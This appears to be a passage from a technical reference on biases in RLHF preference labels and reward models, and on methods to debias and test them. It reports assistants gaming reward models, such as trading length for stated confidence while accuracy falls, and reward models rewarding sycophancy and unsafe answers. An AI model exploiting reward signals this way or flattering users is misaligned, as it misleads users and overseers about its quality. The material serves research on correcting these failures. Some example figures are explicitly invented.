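The facts and reflection tests can give the impression that everyone has consistent preferences hidden behind their mistakes. Economists call the attempt to reconstruct these preferences "preference purification." Infante and colleagues think this picture is wrong because it treats a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason in psychology to believe in such an agent.

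In their main argument, a cafeteria customer called Joe buys either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but those facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a reasoning error. Removing Joe's errors would then reveal no stable preference between cake and fruit.

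Some philosophers defend the idea of purified preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases them on whether a person's attitudes are consistent with each other, so it doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli answers several objections, including that these theories assume such an agent and that informed preferences are hard to reconstruct in practice. But consistency alone wouldn't settle the coffee mug case, because it shows that $3.12 and $7.12 conflict but not which to drop.

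*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the dispute to a choice between two principles. One is that the preferences that count shouldn't vary with context. The other is consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own choices should have the final say. Keeping both is hard when people's choices change with context.

The critique barely weakens the case for removing position effects. If annotators choose whichever response comes first, counterbalancing gives the two responses equal scores, and developers need not assume that the annotators had an underlying preference for one. The critique matters more for length and warmth. If the preferred length changes with every reasonable wording, developers should stop looking for a true preference and openly choose a default.

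### The charge of paternalism

A developer who overrules annotators can look paternalistic, replacing what people chose with what the developer thinks they should have chosen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler answer the general charge of paternalism with their cafeteria example. The cafeteria's director has to put something at the front, so influencing customers is unavoidable. A reward model likewise has to score a warm answer above, below or level with a plain one. But having to choose a score doesn't show that any particular score serves the user's real preferences.

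Another reply starts from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point that annotators usually judge how well a response meets a standard, such as helpfulness, and not how much they would personally enjoy it. Correcting a label that favors a false answer therefore doesn't deprive the annotator of anything, just as correcting an exam marker's mistake doesn't deprive the marker. This answers the charge for annotators, but not for users who want something the developer has decided to withhold.

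The best reply depends on whether the user is mistaken. If someone wants a false answer only because they believe it, correcting them serves their own aims. If they know that an answer is flattering and still want it, withholding it is paternalistic, and the developer should defend doing so as a policy, not describe it as removing noise. Infante and colleagues discuss work by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who distinguish rational persuasion from exploiting flaws in people's decisions. An assistant can explain why it thinks a plan is weak and still let the user ask for encouragement.

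How far developers may overrule annotators also depends on what they wanted from the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the developers' judgement to more cases, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The table has four rows because it separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

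| Role of annotators | If developers disagree with them | If annotators disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgement | Developers can overrule them | Usually noise |
| Evidence about facts | Developers should weigh it against other evidence | Mostly error on one side |
| Evidence about what a community thinks | Developers' own opinions are beside the point | Part of the finding, so keep the proportions |
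| Authority | Developers should follow the decision, within limits | A fair procedure, such as a vote, has to settle it |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, fits the first row. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their judgements to select annotators. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, an approach Coyne classifies as evidence.

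Coyne argues that a group of annotators has authority only if it is random or representative and developers agree to be bound by its judgments. Few annotation projects meet these conditions. A company that claims to follow the public's values while correcting annotators towards its own would shift responsibility for the results without giving up control.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing what role annotators play in each. Developers might treat annotators' judgements of accuracy as evidence, have annotators apply the company's preferred style on the developers' behalf, and let a representative group decide contested values. A single question such as "Which response is better?" combines these judgements.

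### Verdicts on ten influences

The table applies the tests to the influences in this reference. These are default verdicts, and a particular product may justify a different one.

| Influence | Exists for the user? | Reversed by facts? | Endorsed on reflection? | A difference people are entitled to? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No | No fact about the response is involved | No | No | Remove |
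| Fatigue | No, the tiredness is the annotator's | Often, after a careful second reading | No | No | Remove |
| Length | Yes | If the extra text is padding | Depends on the content | Yes, for detail | Separate detail from padding |
| Formatting | If the product displays it | Sometimes, if it disguises weak content | Usually, if it helps reading | Yes | Reproduce where it displays, and let users change it |
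| Warmth | Yes | Rarely | Often | Yes | Reproduce between equally accurate answers |
| Agreement with the user | Yes | Often, if the user is wrong | Doubtful if the user is wrong | On matters of opinion | Remove any reward for endorsing false claims |
| Confident error | Yes | Yes | No | No | Correct the label |
| Refusals | Yes | Sometimes, if the risk was unclear | Varies | Only if others are safe | Follow a written policy |
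| Expertise | Its consequences do | It supplies the facts | Usually for accuracy | Yes, for expert taste | Reproduce experts' corrections, but not their taste for everyone |
| Values | Yes | Sometimes, if they rest on false beliefs | Usually | Yes, within limits | Keep the disagreement |

Judging the influence of expertise requires both the user test and the facts test. A patient can't evaluate an answer as a doctor can, but is harmed if the dose is wrong. The doctor's correction therefore reflects what the patient would choose with the same knowledge, while the doctor's preference for technical language doesn't unless the patient shares it.

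Agreement with the user is a difficult influence to judge because theories of well-being can differ on whether it benefits the user. A user who hears that their business plan is brilliant may feel better for a while and may want to keep hearing it, so hedonist and simple desire theories give some support to the flattering answer. An informed-desire theory supports the honest answer if the user wants the business to succeed. An objective-list theory that includes knowledge supports honesty even if the user would rather not know. Developers who penalise flattery are relying on an informed-desire or objective-list theory, or on a view about what an assistant is for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour starting from the assistant's purpose. They would train assistants towards an agreed ideal of good assistance, which includes respecting the user's values and refusing to directly harm others.

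User preferences alone can't determine when a model should refuse, since someone who wants help with a crime has reason to mark down a refusal. Context also matters, since people may want caution in safety-critical work and dislike it in casual conversation, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Developers can set the limits in a written policy, then use preference labels to learn which of two acceptable refusals is clearer or less preachy.

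Even when an influence deserves a place in the reward, its strength matters. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, reward models differed from the human majority in 39.4% of judgements. Developers who decide to reproduce people's liking for lists still need to check that the reward model doesn't favour lists far more than people do.

### Length as the hard case

Length passes the user test, but the other tests give different answers depending on what the extra words contain. Suppose researchers add 100 words to an answer in three different ways. Annotators compare each longer version with the original, first in the ordinary task and then after learning exactly what the extra text adds. The last two columns split the informed annotators into equal groups by whether they generally want short or full answers. The results are invented:

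| The extra 100 words | Longer version chosen, ordinary task | Chosen by informed annotators | Those who want short answers | Those who want full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 55% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| A worked example | 65% | 65% | 45% | 85% |
| A warning about a dangerous drug combination | 60% | 85% | 80% | 90% |

Padding fails the facts test because annotators slightly prefer it only until they learn that it adds nothing. After that, even those who want full answers lean against it. The reward model should therefore score padding lower, although the ordinary labels favour it.

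Whether to include the worked example is a matter of taste, because the two groups want different things and information doesn't change the overall preference. A single score would favour the example by 0.62, which suits one group and slightly annoys the other. But even people who like short answers want the warning once they understand it, so a taste for brevity doesn't justify leaving it out.

A correction based on word count would get all three rewards wrong. In the ordinary task, annotators choose the longer version 60% of the time on average, so a reward for length alone would be 0.41 in each case. Removing it would set all three rewards to zero, but the informed choices imply −0.62 for the padding, 0.62 for the example and 1.73 for the warning. A reward model takes the text as input and could learn to distinguish these additions, but it needs labels that distinguish them.

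*BA-DPO* (2026) trains an assistant directly on preference labels and relies on the developer to name an attribute, such as length, as a bias. It then estimates how strongly each annotator leans towards that attribute and corrects for the lean. This is reasonable if annotators are favouring padding, but if they lean differently because they want different amounts of detail, the method will remove a taste that users may share. The method can't distinguish these cases, because naming the attribute as a bias is a normative assumption. In the experiments, correcting for length left a second attribute's influence in place, so developers need to decide separately whether to correct for each attribute.

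The context often shows how much detail a user wants. Someone who asks for a phone number needs one line, and someone who asks for help understanding a proof may need two pages. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people can often decide how to trade off correctness against verbosity within a single context, such as maths homework, even though no one trade-off works in every context. They suggest learning a separate score for each value and weighting the scores by context.

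When nothing in the context helps, developers still have to pick a default, and they can compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose a short answer takes 20 seconds to read and a full one 60. A user who gets the short answer and wants more spends another 5 seconds asking and 60 reading, or 85 in total. If a share *s* of users want the full answer, starting with the short one saves time on average when

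$$20(1-s)+85s<60$$

which is true when *s* is below about 62%. This counts only reading time, and it assumes that users can tell when the short answer has left out something they need. They often can't when the missing part is a warning, so the short answer should include it.

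## Training and testing a reward model on that decision

Developers can act on a verdict by changing the labels, the training procedure or the finished reward model. The table lists methods that suit each verdict.

| Verdict | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Position | A term that absorbs the effect in training and drops out at scoring |
| Remove | Fatigue | An estimate of how reliable each annotator is |
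| Separate good from bad uses | Length | Edited pairs added to the training data |
| Correct the label, or follow a policy | Confident errors, refusals | Relabelling |
| Reproduce within limits | Warmth, formatting | Separate scores for correctness and style |
| Keep the disagreement | Values | A range of scores for each response, as described earlier |

### Terms that drop out at scoring

The position term, *b*, is the simplest to handle. Developers add it to the margin during training and leave it out when the reward model scores responses. This works because the text of a response contains no information about where the response appeared on the annotator's screen, so the reward model can't learn the position effect and *b* accounts for it.

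A length term is less dependable. The reward model can infer length from the response itself, so training can divide the effect of length between the term and the model in many ways that fit the labels equally well. Dropping the term after training therefore removes an unpredictable part of that effect.

Annotators also differ in how far position sways them. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, assume that each annotator judges a share *m* of pairs on merit and lets irrelevant features decide the rest:

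$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{m}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}+\frac{1-m}{1+e^{-bx}}$$

Here *x* is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and *b* is the annotator's bias toward whichever option is on the left. The model can include other features, such as the background design of a page, but it ranks items by *r* alone.

Suppose an annotator judges 80% of pairs on merit and picks the left response in 90% of the rest. A response that would win 70% of the time on merit then wins 74% of the time on the left and 58% on the right. One that would win 99% of the time on merit wins 97% on the left but 81% on the right. With the simpler position term and a *b* of 0.32, it would win more than 98% of the time in either position. Developers can use pairs with an obvious winner to test which model fits their annotators better.

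### Weighting annotators by reliability

Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, gives each annotator a reliability, η. If *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, then

$$P(\text{label for A})=\eta p+(1-\eta)(1-p)$$

An η of 1 means that the annotator follows the scores, and 0.5 means that they choose at random. Someone who judges 70% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest has an η of 0.85. Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT treats an annotator who favours one position as random, so their labels have no effect on the estimated scores.

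In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the margin by a competence value for each annotator. The value ranges from 1 for an ideal annotator, through 0 for a random one, to −1 for one who reverses every preference. They estimate competence and scores together, whereas Crowd-BT needs items with known answers to start. Labels alone can't settle which sign is correct, because reversing the sign of every score and every competence value gives the same predictions, so developers still have to assume that most annotators have positive competence.

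An older method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a table of errors for each annotator. The table gives the chance of each possible label for each possible true answer, so it can represent someone who calls too many ties. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error tables to work out how likely each answer is for every pair.
2. Use those probabilities to update the error tables.

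Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds that A is better are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4$$

The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being better, although B won the vote.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The method raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, and the researchers left the ties out of training. They also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed, and trained assistants directly on the labels without a reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the method raised one Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered the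 corresponding Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The reliability estimates require many labels from each annotator. Many of the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged to annotators who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers grouped judgements by their position in each pair's list. Each group may therefore mix judgements from different people.

These methods are risky when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose only one annotator in five spots the errors in a set of attractive wrong answers. The other four outvote that person, so the method counts the correct labels as mistakes and gives the best annotator less weight in the next round. A sample of pairs with known answers can prevent this. The methods also assume that each pair has one true answer, or each response one true score, so they work better for factual errors than for differences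 in values.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their edited pairs on four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference labels. The models' disagreement with annotators averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while annotators preferred it in 33.7%.

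Some of this disagreement would remain even with a perfect reward model. Annotators chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so if their majority choices were nearly random, any reward model would fail to match many of them.

The training data contained milder imbalances. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on edited pairs, but slightly negatively with annotators' choices.

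Part of the exaggeration would occur even if the reward model learned the strength of the annotators' preference exactly. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a margin of 0.18 between the two responses' scores. If a reward model learns that margin and two responses differ only in jargon, it scores the jargon version higher every time, so a slight preference among annotators becomes a 100% preference in the test.

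Training the assistant can then turn the small margin of 0.18 into a strong tendency to use jargon. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the assistant's original behaviour. With a penalty strength of 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by *e*<sup>0.18/0.05</sup>, or about 37. If the assistant originally gave the two versions equally often, it would now give the one with jargon 97% of the time.

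### Adding edited pairs to the training data

To weaken these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the chosen response as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results differed by feature:

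| Feature | Change in disagreement with annotators (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The new pairs penalised lists and sycophancy even though, before retraining, the reward models favoured lists about as much as annotators did and favoured sycophancy slightly less.

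This happened because the feature appeared only in losing responses. Adding a feature only to losing responses is appropriate for padding, but not for a feature that should make no difference. For a feature of that kind, developers can add it to the chosen response in half of the new pairs and to the rejected response in the other half. For length, they can use informed annotators' choices, so that a longer response wins if it adds a useful warning and loses if it adds padding.

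### Relabelling

Developers who know which labels are wrong can change them directly. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters often rejected responses that correctly refused toxic requests. The researchers then ranked the response pairs by how strongly this refusal feature appeared, reversed up to 1,000 labels at the top of the list, and trained a reward model on the resulting dataset.

On the safety part of RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, which is still less than half. The original reward model had therefore learned to prefer unsafe answers, and a small number of labels strongly influenced that preference. Accuracy on the other parts, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of uncertainty.

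The same relabelling changed the site's ranking of AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Reversing a label overrules the voter, so it needs the kind of written policy described in the previous section. Developers should also read a sample of the affected pairs, because a feature that usually marks a correct refusal will sometimes mark an unnecessary one. Tests on harmless requests can show whether the new labels have made the reward model favour refusing in general.

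### Separate scores for correctness and style

Developers can train one score on judgements of correctness and another on judgements of style, such as warmth, then decide how to combine them. If they add the scores, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one by being warm enough. Suppose a correct, plain answer scores 2 for correctness and 0 for warmth, while a wrong, warm answer scores 1 and 4. If warmth has a weight of 0.3, the wrong answer totals 2.2 and the correct one 2.0. Capping warmth's contribution at 0.5 lowers the wrong answer's total to 1.5, while warmth can still decide between equally correct answers.

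Annotators in Hosking and colleagues' experiment rated off-topic responses as less factual, so the correctness score may still reward style if it is trained on ordinary ratings. Labels from experts or from items with known answers reduce this problem.

Separate treatment also lets developers adapt an assistant to one of a user's preferences, such as paragraphs over lists, without also adapting it to others, such as their politics. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment their own weight for paragraphs versus lists and left all other weights unchanged. With 16 conversations per annotator, this raised the score for predicting that person's other choices by a small amount, up to 1.1 points.

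### Correcting a finished reward model

Some newer methods try to separate causes inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation of a response into a part that should determine the score and a part that should not. It reports scores that are less sensitive to length and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes while the model scores a response and targets features that software can count, such as exclamation marks and bold text.

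Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, describe a correction that requires no retraining. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over long answers and over short answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction *d* that represents length. They then removed that direction from every response:

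$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(d\cdot h)\,d$$

They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained not to prefer length, picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers in both cases. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the removal raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

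The method also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The correction did not fix sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so a reward model can't separate sycophancy from justified agreement unless it can detect whether the user is right.

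### When one correction creates another problem

Removing one influence can strengthen another. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens in a response. The table compares training without the penalty and with the largest penalty they used:

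| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the assistant stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The penalty caused the fall in trivia accuracy, since training without it had changed neither that nor confidence. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Cutting a phrase such as "I may be wrong" both shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident. But a small rise in confidence doesn't by itself explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, so the penalty may also have removed useful reasoning.

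The researchers proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. Their proof uses four starting assistants that end up behaving differently under the same corrected reward model, although the test results are identical because the test responses are the same.

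They also re-tested a published length correction. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger correlation with length than before. The within-prompt correlation matters more because reward models are used to rank responses to the same prompt.

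Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that the correction had worked. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained assistant's outputs but didn't track the other features that might have changed.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the damage

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which they set aside from the same dataset before training. Wu tested how well this reveals bad labels by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and leaving the test labels alone. The table shows the results for the smaller of two reward models:

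| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A developer would probably overlook a 0.9-point drop, even though the order changed in 11% of test pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher. Random label reversals, like random guesses, mostly shrink the margin between the two scores. Even if 30% of labels are reversed, an 80% preference for A falls only to 62%, so A still scores higher and accuracy may not change. In Wu's experiment, the average margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

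Errors on close pairs did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels had the largest margins. Real annotators are also more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so an experiment that reverses labels at random may understate the harm.

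As the labels got worse, the correlation between scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, the labels contained no information about quality or length, but scores and length still had a rank correlation of 0.39, which must have come from the model or its training. A reward model that gives long responses higher scores therefore doesn't prove that its annotators preferred them.

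To measure the practical effect, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model choose the best, and graded the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. When a reward model was trained with half the labels reversed, its choices were no better than random ones, but its own scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The grading model was also trained on HH-RLHF, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the same loss.

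Held-out labels also contain the mistakes that annotators share, so a reward model can score higher by learning those mistakes. In the earlier example, annotators chose the padded response 55% of the time until they learned that the padding added nothing. A reward model that always favours padding would agree with 55% of the labels they gave before learning this, while one that always rejects it would agree with only 45%, so held-out accuracy would favour the wrong model by ten points.

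### A checklist of tests

1. **Both orders.** Check that the labels are counterbalanced, and estimate the position effect in them. A reward model that scores responses separately can't see their order, but if one AI model's responses usually came first, it may learn to favour that model's style. If the reward model reads both responses together, swap them and check that it prefers the same one.

2. **Edited pairs.** Test each influence separately, including those the correction didn't target. Compare the average margin with the size the developers intended, because the share of wins can make a tiny preference look absolute. For length, include padding, useful detail and necessary warnings. For agreement, include users who are right and users who are wrong.

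3. **Items with known answers.** Pair correct answers with wrong ones that are at least as well written, and report accuracy by subject and difficulty. Include correct answers that are long, plain or openly uncertain. None of these items should appear in the training data.

4. **Margins.** Collect many independent labels for a sample of pairs, convert the choice rates to log-odds, and compare them with the reward model's margins. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a related measure, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences in score, ignoring which response is ahead. A value of 1 is ideal and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about strength. True scores are unknown for real responses, so developers would have to use choice rates as a substitute. With 20 labels per pair, a 70% choice rate is uncertain by about 20 points either way, which will make the correlation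 look weaker than it is.

5. **Results by annotator group.** Report accuracy and margins separately for experts and non-experts, for countries or languages, and for groups with different tastes. An overall accuracy of 70% could mean 78% for four fifths of annotators and 38% for the rest. Where a group disagrees with the reward model, check whether the cause is an error, a taste or a value before changing the labels.

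6. **Responses the reward model selects.** Have it choose the best of many responses from at least two different assistants, or use it for a short training run. Compare the results before and after the correction, and measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. People or items with known answers should judge the quality, since the reward model's own score can rise while the responses get no better.
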